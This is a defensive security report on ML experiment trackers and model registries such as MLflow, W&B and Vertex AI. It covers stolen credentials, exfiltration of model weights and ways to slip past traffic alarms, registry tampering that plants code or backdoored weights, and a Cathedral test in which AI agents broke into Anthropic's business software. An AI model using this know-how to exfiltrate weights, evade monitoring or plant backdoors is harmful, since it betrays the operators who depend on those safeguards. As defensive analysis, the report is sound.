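An intruder who can read the database can learn which models exist, how well they perform and where their files are. The database can also contain traces with customers' messages. MLflow can move older traces to a storage bucket, so someone who gets into only the bucket may still find them. In some installations the database may also hold a password, because MLflow accepts FTP storage addresses that include one and records each experiment's storage location.

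A server that runs MLflow's gateway also holds keys for outside model providers. Criminals who steal these keys can resell access to the models at the victim's expense. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites research by Google and its security company Mandiant that put the cost of such fraud at up to $100,000 in a day.

If an MLflow server uses the default proxied access and has no login, an outsider can download models through it without a cloud credential. Dan McInerney, the Protect AI researcher who found the first path traversal flaw, told Constantin that even a password in front of the server wouldn't stop one user from downloading another's models. MLflow's newer permissions can stop this, but only for requests that go through MLflow. Someone who has stolen the server's cloud credentials can access the bucket directly, where only the cloud provider's rules apply.

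Those rules also determine whether the intruder can reach data outside the bucket. If an administrator has let the server's role read every bucket in the bank's account, the intruder could copy the full payments history, even if nobody had ever saved it in MLflow.

### What IBM's researchers took with stolen logins

X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to attack their own systems, has studied this kind of theft in detail. Its researchers assumed that an intruder already had someone's valid credentials and examined what the intruder could do with them. They did not look for new flaws.

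*Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, January 2025) describes attacks on three hosted platforms. In the Azure ML attack, the intruder tricked a data scientist into approving a login and then copied the models that person could access. In the BigML attack, the intruder found an access key in public source code and used it to download private datasets. In the Vertex AI attack, the intruder started with malicious software on one employee's computer, moved through the company's network to a machine learning engineer's computer, and took the engineer's Google token. The intruder then used the token to export a model to a storage bucket and download it.

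*Becoming the trainer*, a follow-up study by Hawkins, covered MLflow and Amazon SageMaker. The MLflow server required a login, but a data scientist had left the username and password in plain text in a notebook. An intruder who got into the notebook could use them to download a registered model and all its files.

On SageMaker, the intruder needed only read access to the service and to S3. Read access is enough for theft, but administrators often treat read-only accounts as low risk because they can't break anything.

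Hawkins reports that the team had carried out the follow-up study's attacks for clients, so the attacks work outside a laboratory. The studies don't show how often an intruder gets suitable credentials or how many clients noticed the attacks.

#### Detecting the theft

Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, and Hawkins later published some. The rule for SageMaker searches Amazon's logs for a single identity, at a single network address, that does all of the following within 24 hours:

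- lists the available models
- looks up the details of one
- downloads a file from storage
- checks whether the bucket keeps old versions of its files

The rule found the simulated theft, but a data scientist might do much the same in ordinary work. Other security companies also have difficulty telling the two apart. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious ML model download* describes an alert for this kind of access, rated only "informational". Microsoft argues that companies have come to accept behaviour from AI workloads that would be suspicious anywhere else, and that their detection tools mostly don't flag it.

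For MLflow, Hawkins recommends turning on the web server's access log, sending it to a central system, and searching it for requests that list model versions or download artifacts. The suggested settings are for the Gunicorn web server and need adapting for Uvicorn, which MLflow now uses by default. Switching back to Gunicorn instead would turn off the host and origin checks that protect MLflow from malicious web pages.

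The server's log also may not record the download itself. Since version 3.15.0, MLflow's web interface has been able to use presigned URLs to download files directly from Amazon's storage. The tracking server handles the request for the URL, but only the storage provider can log the download.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A company might notice a model's theft from the amount of data leaving its network, depending on the model's size.

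A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 GB. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, so a thief could finish between hourly traffic checks.

A fine-tuning adapter is much quicker to copy. Adapters vary in size, but one with 50 million parameters at two bytes each would occupy 100 MB and take less than a second.

A copy also has to stand out from normal traffic to trigger an alarm. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), companies that run models for customers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. The table assumes 300 GB a day.

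| | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second | Share of a day's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 47% |
| 50-million-parameter adapter | 100 MB | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds | 0.03% |

An alarm on total daily traffic should detect the theft of the large model, though perhaps only after the copy is complete. A thief could avoid that by spreading the copy over 30 days, which would add less than 2% to each day's traffic. A thief could also split the copy between machines. If an intruder controlled 10,000 servers, an extreme case that the same paper considers, each would send only 14 MB.

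The adapter is too small to trigger any practical alarm on data volume. The bank's fraud model might be smaller still, since many scikit-learn models are only a few megabytes.

Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic is more useful than an alarm alone, because it gives defenders time to respond. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes how the AI company restricts the flow of data out of the environments where it keeps its model weights, so that files that large take a long time to steal. At ten megabits per second, the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than a day to copy, but the adapter would take only 80 seconds.

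Both measures also have to cover the route the thief uses. Someone with stolen cloud credentials can download files directly from the storage provider to their own machine. This traffic never crosses the bank's network, so an alarm or speed limit there would have no effect.

For small models, watching who opens the file makes more sense. If only the production service should read the approved fraud model, the bank can set an alarm for any read by another identity, whatever the file's size.

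### What a victim can undo

A stolen temporary credential expires on its own, and the bank can cancel it sooner fairly easily. On AWS, the credentials a user gets for a role last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. An administrator can block every credential issued for the role before a chosen time, as AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains. This also cuts off legitimate users and programs until they get new credentials, so MLflow might briefly be unable to save models.

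The bank would have to fix the flaw first, or at least cut off access to it. Otherwise, the intruder could use the same flaw to request a new credential as soon as the old one stopped working.

A long-lived key is more dangerous than temporary credentials because it works until somebody disables it. The procedure for cancelling temporary credentials doesn't affect long-lived keys, because it relies on an issue time that appears only in requests signed with temporary credentials. An administrator who used only this procedure could leave the intruder with a working key. BigML's access keys never expire, so Hawkins and Thompson recommend replacing them frequently.

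Cancelling either kind of credential prevents further use of it but doesn't undo what the intruder has already done. For example, if the server's role had permission to create accounts or keys, the administrator would also have to find and remove any the intruder had created.

The bank can't take back a copied model or dataset. A thief could test payments against the stolen fraud model in private until some got past it, then try them on the bank. The bank could train a replacement, but a model trained on similar data might miss many of the same payments. A competitor with a stolen language model could save much of the cost of developing its own. If the thief copied customers' records, the customers are worse off than the bank, because nobody can replace a payment history.

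### Reducing what one intrusion can reach

Since the bank can't undo the theft of a model, it makes sense to limit how many models and datasets an intruder could get from one server.

#### A narrow identity for each project

The fraud and marketing teams could each have their own tracking server, with a cloud role that can reach only that team's bucket. MLflow's workspaces can separate the teams on one server with less work, but if that server uses a single role for both teams' files, anyone who steals its credentials can reach all of them.

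In Amazon's managed version of MLflow, an administrator can grant separate permissions for using MLflow, managing its servers and giving a server access to storage. AWS's *Set up IAM permissions for MLflow* also describes how one role can serve both a team's users and its tracking server. That saves some effort, but it also gives users the server's storage access.

#### Separate storage for valuable weights

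A tracking server needs to save models during training but may not need access to the finished version. The bank could copy each approved model to a second bucket that the production service can read and the tracking server can't, and delete the original. An intruder on the tracking server could then take only experiments and rejected versions. Some of these might be nearly as good as the approved model, so Hawkins recommends regularly deleting artifacts that nobody needs.

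Hawkins also suggests accepting storage requests only from certain network addresses. This would stop a thief from using stolen credentials from their own computer, but not from sending requests through the compromised server. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its own model weights. That would be too slow for everyday experiments but reasonable for a few very valuable models.

#### Short-lived credentials

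Replacing permanent keys with roles gives an intruder less time to use any credentials they find. Users' credentials matter as much as the server's, since all of IBM's attacks relied on obtaining valid credentials at some point. Hawkins recommends expiry dates on access tokens, multi-factor authentication, and keeping passwords in a secrets manager instead of in notebooks. Short-lived credentials achieve little if a flaw in the server lets an outsider request new ones, so any such flaw also needs fixing.

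#### Logs of reads as well as writes

Copying a model doesn't change it, so a log of changes won't record the theft. Cloud providers often log reads only if a customer asks them to. AWS leaves operations on stored data out of its logs by default and charges extra to include them, according to its *Logging data events*. Google also requires customers to turn on the equivalent logs for its storage, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*.

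Hawkins's rule for SageMaker depends on these logs. Without them, Amazon would still record that someone had listed the models, but not the download, so the rule would never match.

Training jobs can read the same files thousands of times, so logging every read may be expensive. Amazon lets customers choose which operations to log, and the bank could start with reads from the bucket that holds its approved models. The bank should store the logs where the tracking server's role can't delete them.

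### Whether anyone has stolen weights through a tracker

There seems to be no public case of an outsider stealing model weights through an experiment tracker or model registry. The closest evidence comes from researchers at IBM, who copied models from registries with their clients' permission, and at Unit 42, who copied deployed models within their own Vertex AI test project. In the August 2026 attacks on MLflow, SecurityWeek reported the theft of credentials and secrets but not of models.

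Criminals used another route to reach weights at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers and had two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated group took billing information, customers' secrets, datasets and other AI-related data. According to 林, the intruders also gained access to incomplete model weights.

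Fireworks AI discovered the first breach on October 6, when it noticed unauthorised use of an internal credential. It initially found no sign that anyone had opened customers' models or datasets. On October 24, intruders used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach its development machines and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company notified customers of this breach on November 9. None of these reports mentions a tracker or registry as the way in.

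The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen. A company that doesn't log reads may never learn that someone copied its model, and the thief has no need to reveal it. The attackers who targeted MLflow in August sought credentials that could open storage buckets, and if some of them went on to copy models, their victims might have no record of it.

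## From a tampered model registry to code running in production

An intruder needs only read access to a registry to steal a model. Write access can be more useful, because production services automatically fetch and load whichever version the registry marks as current. An intruder who replaces a bank's fraud model may be able to run code on the production service that handles live payments, and on the computer of every employee who loads the model.

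The intruder doesn't have to break into any of those machines. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't help, because the production service starts the download.

### From write access to running code

The attack has four stages, and the bank could stop it at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining write access | The intruder uses an open server, a stolen login or an unpatched flaw | Logins, updates and narrow storage permissions |
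| Changing the model | The intruder adds a version and moves the alias, or overwrites an existing file | Separate rights to upload and to promote, and storage that refuses to overwrite files |
| Waiting for a fetch | A production service asks for the current version | A setting that names one exact version and its hash |
| Loading | The model's code runs with the service's permissions | A signature check before loading, a format without code, and isolation |

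An attacker who adds a new version and moves the alias to it leaves a record in the registry that a colleague might notice. Overwriting the existing file in the artifact store is harder to spot, because the registry still shows the same version number. It also requires no rights in the registry, and the tracking server's cloud credentials may be enough.

W&B's *Reference an artifact version with aliases* explains that W&B automatically gives the alias "latest" to the newest version linked to a registry collection. If a production service loads "latest", anyone who can link a version to that collection can change what runs in production without anyone's approval.

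The intruder may not have to wait long for the altered file to be downloaded. KServe normally downloads a model from storage again each time it starts another copy of a service (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*), so a rise in traffic could be enough to bring in the altered file. Copies already running would keep the old model, so the service might give inconsistent answers for a while.

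### JFrog's infection chain

JFrog used its six-platform study to show how one infected user could lead to an infected registry and then to everyone who uses it. The chain applies to registries such as MLflow, W&B and ZenML:

1. The attacker uploads an attractive but malicious model to a public site such as Hugging Face.
2. A data scientist downloads and loads it, and the attacker's code runs on the data scientist's machine.
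3. The attacker takes over the company's registry from there. The registry may have no login, the data scientist's machine may hold a password for it, or the attacker may exploit a flaw.
4. The attacker adds malicious code to every model in the registry.
5. Servers and colleagues fetch the latest versions as part of their normal work, and each of them becomes infected.

JFrog showed at the Black Hat security conference that attackers could do this, but did not report that anyone had. The first step is the best documented. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months.

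The fourth step depends on the data scientist's permissions. If the bank let data scientists add new versions but not change existing files or move the production alias, the attacker would have to wait for someone to approve an infected version. Colleagues who loaded new versions to test them would still be at risk.

### How an outsider could swap a model on its way to Vertex AI

In June 2026, Unit 42 described an attack on Vertex AI that required no access to the victim's project. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explains that the flaw was in Google's Python client library, which copies a model to a staging bucket before registering it. If the user didn't name a bucket, the library generated a name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not whether the user's project owned it.

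Google's bucket names, like Amazon's, are unique across all customers. An attacker who knew the project's ID, which is often public, could therefore create the bucket first. The victim's library would then upload the model to the attacker's bucket without warning.

The attacker had about two and a half seconds to swap the file before Vertex AI read it. Hadad used a small program that started automatically when a file arrived and replaced the model after about 1.4 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, Vertex AI loaded a malicious pickle, which sent the serving machine's credentials to the researcher.

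Those credentials gave access to the same customer's other deployed models, including one with all its trained weights. They also revealed the names of the customer's BigQuery tables, though Hadad doesn't report reading the tables' contents. Unit 42 had copied a customer's other deployed models in much the same way in 2024, so Google's fix for that attack evidently did not fully separate a customer's models from each other.

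The attack worked only if the user hadn't chosen another bucket and the default one didn't exist yet, as in a project new to Vertex AI in that region. Neither condition is a user mistake. Separating the rights to upload and promote models would not have helped, because the victim did both.

Hadad confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library, the latest at the time, and reported it on March 5. Google fixed it in two steps. Version 1.144.0, released on March 31, added a random value to the bucket's name so that an attacker couldn't predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on April 15, 2026, added the missing ownership check, which should protect users even if an attacker learns the name. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no attacks using the flaw, and advises teams to check the library's version in notebooks and automated jobs as well as on production machines.

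#### The related flaw in Vertex AI Experiments

Predictable bucket names also caused a separate flaw, CVE-2026-2473, in Vertex AI Experiments, Google's experiment tracker. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, it affected versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0, and an outsider could have used it to steal models, alter them or run code. OSV's *GHSA-wh2j-26j7-9728* (2026) gives it a score of 7.7.

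Google told customers they didn't need to act on CVE-2026-2473, but according to its bulletin, the mitigation is in version 1.133.0 and later, so upgrading an older copy is still sensible.

The upload flaw had no CVE number when Unit 42 published it, and Google's list of bulletins still had no entry for it at the end of October. A scanner that relies on CVE numbers could therefore flag version 1.132.0 for the Experiments flaw but pass version 1.140.0, which had the upload flaw.

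### Models that run code and models that misbehave

Instead of hiding code in a model, an intruder who can replace it could alter its weights, the numbers it uses to make decisions. For example, they could retrain the fraud model to approve any payment with a certain reference. The file would load normally and contain no unusual instructions, and the model would still catch most fraud.

Altered weights can also lead to malicious code indirectly. In an example from JFrog, a user asks a language model for the best Python package for computer vision, and the altered model recommends one that gives the attacker remote access.

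Most defences work better against one kind of tampering than the other.

| Defence | Against code in the model | Against altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Format that holds only data | Prevents most attacks | No protection |
| Scanner | Catches some known methods | No protection |
| Hash or signature | Detects changes made after hashing or signing | The same |
| Separate right to promote | Stops versions that nobody has approved | The same |
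| Testing the model's answers | Little use, and the code may run during the test | May catch broad changes but miss a hidden trigger |

Hashes and signatures cover both kinds because they detect any change to the file. They can't help if the intruder altered the training data or the training job, because the model was already compromised when the bank signed it.

### Formats that hold only data

Data formats are less safe than their reputation suggests. Digregorio and colleagues examined two that restore a complete model without relying on pickle. One was Keras's own format with its "safe mode" on, and the other was skops, which MLflow offers as its replacement for pickled scikit-learn models. They found three flaws in each that let a malicious model run code.

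Both formats use JSON text to name the Python objects that the library should build. A Keras model could name a function from outside Keras, and the library would run it. Keras fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-1550, in version 3.9 by allowing only a short list of trusted modules. The researchers then found a function inside Keras that a model could use to turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when loading files in its older HDF5 format.

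Two of the three skops flaws resemble MLflow's path traversal flaws. In one, skops checked a full name in the file but used only part of it to choose which function to call, so a harmless-looking name could pass the check and lead to a dangerous function. The developers fixed these two in version 0.12.0. They fixed the third, in which skops silently fell back to pickle, in 0.13.0. A team that moves its models to skops needs version 0.13.0 or later to get all three fixes.

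Google's security team told the researchers that it doesn't consider Keras's safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, and that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. Users seem to trust safe mode much more. In a small survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, 83% worried about malicious code when safe mode was off and 15% when it was on.

Simpler formats leave less room for such flaws. ONNX describes a model as a series of calculations chosen from a fixed list. It can't represent every model and is poorly suited to further training, but the bank's production service only has to score payments. Safetensors, which JFrog recommends, stores only the weights, so the Python code that defines the model must come from elsewhere. If that code is in the same registry, an intruder can alter it instead.

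PyTorch's weights-only mode still uses pickle, but with a restricted loader that accepts only a few types of object. According to MLflow, versions of PyTorch before 2.10 have known flaws in that loader. MLflow therefore refuses to load its newer PyTorch format on those versions when an administrator forbids models from running code.

### Scanners

Scanners search a model file for signs of malicious code without loading it, or run it in isolation and monitor what it does. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on safer ways to load pickles, shows that scanners using a list of forbidden functions can miss dangerous ones that aren't on it.

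With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested the site's scanners by uploading models that exploited the six flaws they had found. The flaws had been public for several weeks, and the researchers had not tried to disguise the files. The site labelled two of the skops models "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. One scanner had reported "No issue" for a format it couldn't check. Another detected the same malicious pickle under some file extensions but not others.

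The scanners also marked harmless Keras models as "Unsafe" because the models contained a feature that attackers can misuse. If such false alarms happen often, users may start ignoring the warnings.

The test involved only about a dozen files, and the scanners may have improved since 2025. Its results are a good reason not to treat a "Safe" label as proof, but not to stop scanning. A scan when a model first enters the company could still catch an ordinary malicious pickle, which is the first step in JFrog's chain. It would do little about a file someone later replaces in the registry, unless the bank scans again before loading.

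### Hashes checked before loading

As with ClearML's check, a hash catches that replacement only if the intruder can't also change the recorded hash. The bank could store the hash in the production service's own configuration. An intruder with full control of the registry could still stop the service from starting, but couldn't make it load another model.

The cost is the convenience of aliases, because somebody has to update the configuration for each release.

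*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that checks a model's hash and the versions of the software packages it depends on before loading it. The check took about 3.3 seconds for a one-gibibyte file and 0.03 seconds for a ten-mebibyte file. Dhekne doesn't present the tool as a way to detect malicious models or to prove who published one.

The timing of the hash check matters more for large models. In Kliukovkin's test of a 140 GB file, calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the time. Calculating it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again.

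The file must also stay unchanged from the time it is checked until it is loaded. The loose folder permissions in CVE-2026-4137, for example, would have let another user alter a model after it had passed a check during download.

### Signatures checked before loading

A signature lets the production service accept new model versions without needing a new hash for each one. The bank's release process signs each approved model with a secret key kept outside the registry, and the service accepts any model with a valid signature.

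Kliukovkin points out several ways that signature checking can fail. An intruder could delete the signature, so the service has to refuse unsigned models as well as badly signed ones. A mode that only logs a warning offers no protection. An intruder could also substitute an old model that the bank signed before discovering a problem with it, or a different model signed with the same key, such as a marketing model in place of the one that decides which payments to block. The service therefore has to check the model's name and, ideally, its version as well as the signer.

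### Separate rights to upload and to promote

If one person can upload a model and another has to promote it, a single stolen login is not enough to change production through the registry.

W&B supports this with protected aliases. Once an administrator protects the alias "production", only registry administrators can assign it. Ordinary members can still add versions and set unprotected aliases. Databricks' older registry, for workspaces that don't use Unity Catalog, has a separate permission level for managing production versions, according to Microsoft's *Access control lists*.

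Until at least June 2026, MLflow used a single edit permission for both adding a model version and moving an alias. Version 3.17.0 added separate permissions for model versions, but it is unclear from MLflow's announcement whether an administrator can now let someone add a version without letting them move an alias. A team should test this with an ordinary account.

These rights apply only inside the registry. Someone with write access to the artifact store can overwrite the approved file, and the protected alias will then lead to the replacement. The person who promotes a model also needs a basis for approving it, such as test results from a separate environment, because nobody can tell from a version number what is in the file.

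### Who signs models and who checks

Model signing has a common standard, but production systems rarely enforce it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. One signature covers all of a model's files, so an intruder who changes only the settings stored with the weights still invalidates it.

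NVIDIA already signs models just before publishing them in NGC, its public catalogue, and users can verify them with its certificate. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that makes signing part of publishing. Signing just before publication protects a model from then on, but a model altered earlier in the company's own storage would also get a valid signature. Maruseac, who works at Google, recommends signing a model as soon as it is trained and verifying it at every use.

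Verification is the weak part. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that checking signatures when a service downloads a model was still a manual step, even for NVIDIA's signed models. Red Hat sells a tool that adds the check, but only to services an administrator has labelled. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, whose developers were still reviewing the idea in July. Major registries all seem to serve unsigned models by default.

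Teams on KServe can also package a model as a container image. Kubernetes can already fetch an image by its exact hash, and existing tools can check its signature before the service starts. However, these tools currently need extra configuration to recognise images that hold models. Most teams still keep models as ordinary files in a bucket. For those files, the bank would have to add its own signature check to the production service's start-up, before the model loads.

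## Hosted trackers as stores of AI labs' research data

A lab that uses a hosted experiment tracker stores its methods on another company's servers, along with the results of every run it logged, including failed ones. Signing a model can show whether somebody has altered it, but doesn't keep the lab's methods secret.

### What a hosted tracker receives

W&B's client library sends settings, measurements, each processor's usage and the text the training script prints. The World Economic Forum's *Weights & Biases*, a short company profile, also lists code, model weights and dataset versions as things users can track. W&B receives weights and datasets only if a team saves them as artifacts, and users have to turn on code saving.

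Teams can also write reports in W&B. A report may explain why the lab ran an experiment and what it concluded, so an intruder wouldn't have to work that out from graphs.

Neptune was a tracker for very large models. According to TechInformed, it logged thousands of measurements from individual layers, the stages that a model's calculations pass through. Researchers use data about layers to find where a model could improve, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI tooling provider Neptune to enhance its model training workflows* (2025).

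### What a rival could infer without the weights

Suppose a lab trains a language model with 40 billion parameters and logs the run to a hosted tracker. An intruder copies the run's record and sells it to a rival. The rival gets no weights, data or code, but could still learn a good deal. (The "loss" in the table is a measure of the model's errors, and tokens are words or parts of words.)

| In the record | What the rival could work out |
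|---|---|
| 500,000 training steps of 4 million tokens each | The model trained on 2 trillion tokens |
| 1,024 GPUs busy for 14 days | The run took about 344,000 GPU-hours, or $860,000 at $2.50 an hour |
| A jump in the loss, then a restart with a lower learning rate | What went wrong and how the lab responded |
| A setting that raises the share of mathematics in the data from 5% to 15% near the end | Part of the lab's training recipe |
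| Test scores that rise in mathematics but stall in coding | The model's strengths and weaknesses, perhaps months before release |

Records of the lab's smaller experiments could be worth more than the record of the big run. Suppose the lab first tried 60 mixtures of training data, each on 64 GPUs for two days, and only four helped. At the same price per GPU-hour, testing the 56 that didn't cost about $430,000. A rival with the records could skip the failures and start from the four that worked.

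Some of the information would be less useful. Loss depends on the training text and on how the lab splits it into tokens, so the rival couldn't tell from a loss of 1.9 whether the lab's model was better than its own. It could use the losses only to compare the lab's runs with one another. Knowing a dataset's name wouldn't give the rival the data, and settings that suit one model may not suit another.

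Run records are also small. One measurement at each of the 500,000 steps would take up about 8 MB at 16 bytes per measurement, so an alarm on the volume of outgoing data would help as little here as it does with a small model.

### Which AI developers have used these services

OpenAI has used both Weights & Biases (W&B) and Neptune. In an old, undated version of W&B's *Customers & case studies*, OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba credits W&B with helping to spread one researcher's insights to the whole team. When OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would buy Neptune, it said the two companies had worked closely on tools for comparing thousands of runs. TechInformed reports that OpenAI was already using Neptune to monitor the training of GPT-scale models.

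Weights & Biases also quotes the developers of LG's reasoning model EXAONE Deep, who call W&B integral to their success. It quotes Pinterest too, which uses W&B for all its experiment tracking. The World Economic Forum's profile names NVIDIA as a user.

A testimonial shows that a company used W&B at some point, but not that it logged its most valuable runs there. The company may have run the software on its own servers instead of W&B's.

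### Who owns them now

CoreWeave (2025), which rents out computing power for AI, announced on May 5, 2025 that it had completed its purchase of W&B. The tracker is still running, so the change of owner didn't force customers to move their records.

Customers can now keep W&B files in CoreWeave's storage, as Weights & Biases' *Bring your own bucket with CoreWeave AI Object Storage* explains. A lab could therefore use CoreWeave's machines to train a model, its storage to hold the weights and its tracker to log the run. An intruder who got into one wouldn't necessarily reach the others, but the lab would be relying on one company for all three.

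OpenAI announced on December 3, 2025 that it had signed an agreement to buy Neptune, for a little under $400 million in stock according to press reports. Neptune's chief executive told customers that the company would wind down its external services. Neptune said the services would shut down by March 5, 2026 at the latest, which gave customers about three months to leave. In the meantime, it offered export tools and limited its work on the product to stability and security fixes.

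An export tool gives a customer a copy of its records but doesn't delete the tracker's copy. This matters more when an AI lab buys the tracker. A Neptune customer that competed with OpenAI, Neptune's buyer, would have wanted written confirmation that Neptune had deleted its runs. It is unclear what happened to records that customers left behind.

### Shared, dedicated and self-hosted

W&B sells its tracker in three forms. Multi-tenant Cloud is a shared service, Dedicated Cloud gives a customer its own installation, and Self-Managed is software that the customer runs.

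| | Shared | Dedicated | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | W&B's Google Cloud account, in storage shared with other customers | W&B's cloud account, in separate storage | The customer's own cloud account or data centre |
| Who can read them | The customer's users and an unspecified group at W&B | The same | The customer's users and administrators |
| Who installs patches | W&B | W&B | The customer |
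| Where a stolen key works | Probably anywhere on the internet | Only at approved addresses, if the customer sets a list | Wherever the customer lets people connect |

In its description of the shared service, Weights & Biases (W&B) doesn't specify which employees can see customers' data or when. Some must have at least limited access, since support staff can restore runs and artifacts for seven days after a customer deletes them. The service has passed SOC 2 Type 2, an outside audit of a company's security controls. W&B provides the audit report on request, and it may include these details.

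Weights & Biases (W&B) says a dedicated instance has its own network, machines and storage. This separation protects a lab from a flaw that lets one customer read another's records. It gives less protection against an intruder inside W&B, because the instance still runs in W&B's cloud accounts.

#### What a private bucket leaves behind

Customers can also supply their own storage bucket, though on the shared service this requires an Enterprise plan. The bucket holds artifacts, media and other files, while Weights & Biases keeps experiment logs, console logs, system metrics, reports and metadata in its central database. A lab that supplies its own bucket therefore keeps its model weights out of W&B's storage, but W&B still has much of what the rival in the example wanted. W&B lists "metrics" under both the database and the bucket, so it is hard to tell where a loss curve is stored.

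W&B also needs access to the bucket to create presigned URLs. For CoreWeave storage, W&B instructs customers to grant it permission to read, write, delete and list files. Anyone who took over W&B's identity could presumably use those permissions. But the customer controls the bucket, so it can log every read and withdraw W&B's access.

An administrator who wants to keep teams' files separate has to choose each team's storage when creating the team, because nobody can change it later. In W&B's example, team Kappa uses the organisation's default bucket and team Omega has its own. Omega can open Kappa's files, though Kappa can't open Omega's, so Kappa also needs its own bucket to keep its files private.

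#### Who gets a patch first

Weights & Biases installs each new release on all its dedicated instances and watches how it performs before publishing it for self-hosting customers, who choose when to upgrade. The company fixes critical and high-severity bugs in patch releases as needed, and advises self-hosting customers to update at least once a quarter. A customer who updates only once a quarter could run a server with a critical flaw for up to three months after the fix is released.

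Self-hosting doesn't remove the need to trust W&B either. According to Weights & Biases' *W&B Self-Managed deployment overview*, the installation normally fetches configuration changes from a central W&B server and applies them. An intruder who controlled that server might be able to alter customers' installations. A lab can avoid this by using W&B's version for networks without an internet connection, but it must then bring in every update by hand.

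### What a stolen key opens

A lab's own employees can undo much of this protection by leaking an API key. According to Weights & Biases, the key for a team's service account gives access to one team, while an organisation-wide key gives access to every team. A personal key authenticates as its owner, so it should give access to whatever that person can see. For a researcher in a lab that shares results freely, this could be most of the lab's work.

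Researchers at Wiz looked for exposed secrets from the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. They searched the companies' main GitHub pages, deleted code repositories and developers' copies. SecurityWeek reports that 65% of the firms with a presence on GitHub had leaked secrets, including W&B keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* applies the same percentage to all 50 firms. Wiz found a leak even at a company with no public repositories and only 14 members, probably because it also checked what members published under their own names.

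At one company that Wiz did not name, several leaked Weights & Biases keys exposed private training datasets, according to TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub*. The company also leaked a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models.

These leaks came from W&B's customers, so they are not evidence of a breach at W&B, but they suggest that an intruder may not need one. The Weave flaw was different because W&B's own software could expose users' keys.

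### The intrusion at Anthropic

An intrusion in October 2026 showed that an outsider can learn a lot about a lab without reaching its models. Cathedral, a security startup, ran AI agents against Anthropic under a programme that lets outside researchers test the company's systems. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

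Neither company has named the software, and nothing published suggests that it was an experiment tracker. The comparison is useful because a rival can learn what a lab is trying and how well it works from messages about unreleased models, much as it can from run records.

The "under 12 hours" in the headlines apparently leaves out earlier failed attempts. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the business software was a much easier target.

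Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, writes that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also stopped using the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix. A lab would find it harder to switch off its tracker in the middle of a training run.

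The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security risk and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells security products, so it benefits if the intrusion looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that every company with connected outside software has, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

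### One large target or many small ones

Attackers have more reason to target a supplier that serves many labs than any one of its customers. W&B's old customer page claimed more than 700 companies as customers, and a single flaw in a shared service could expose many of them at once. A similar breach hit Mercor, which handles data from several model companies. Tom's Hardware traces it to an earlier breach at LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to language models. Information from the Mercor breach then helped outsiders get into Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. Some of Mercor's customers were reconsidering their contracts.

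The argument for hosting is that small teams are often bad at running servers. Attackers tried to exploit the MLflow webhook flaw within hours of its CVE assignment. A hosting company can patch every customer's server at once, whereas each self-hosting team has to hear about the flaw and find someone to install the fix. CrowdSec's figures on MLflow's login-bypass flaw also support this argument, since about a third of the targets were small offices.

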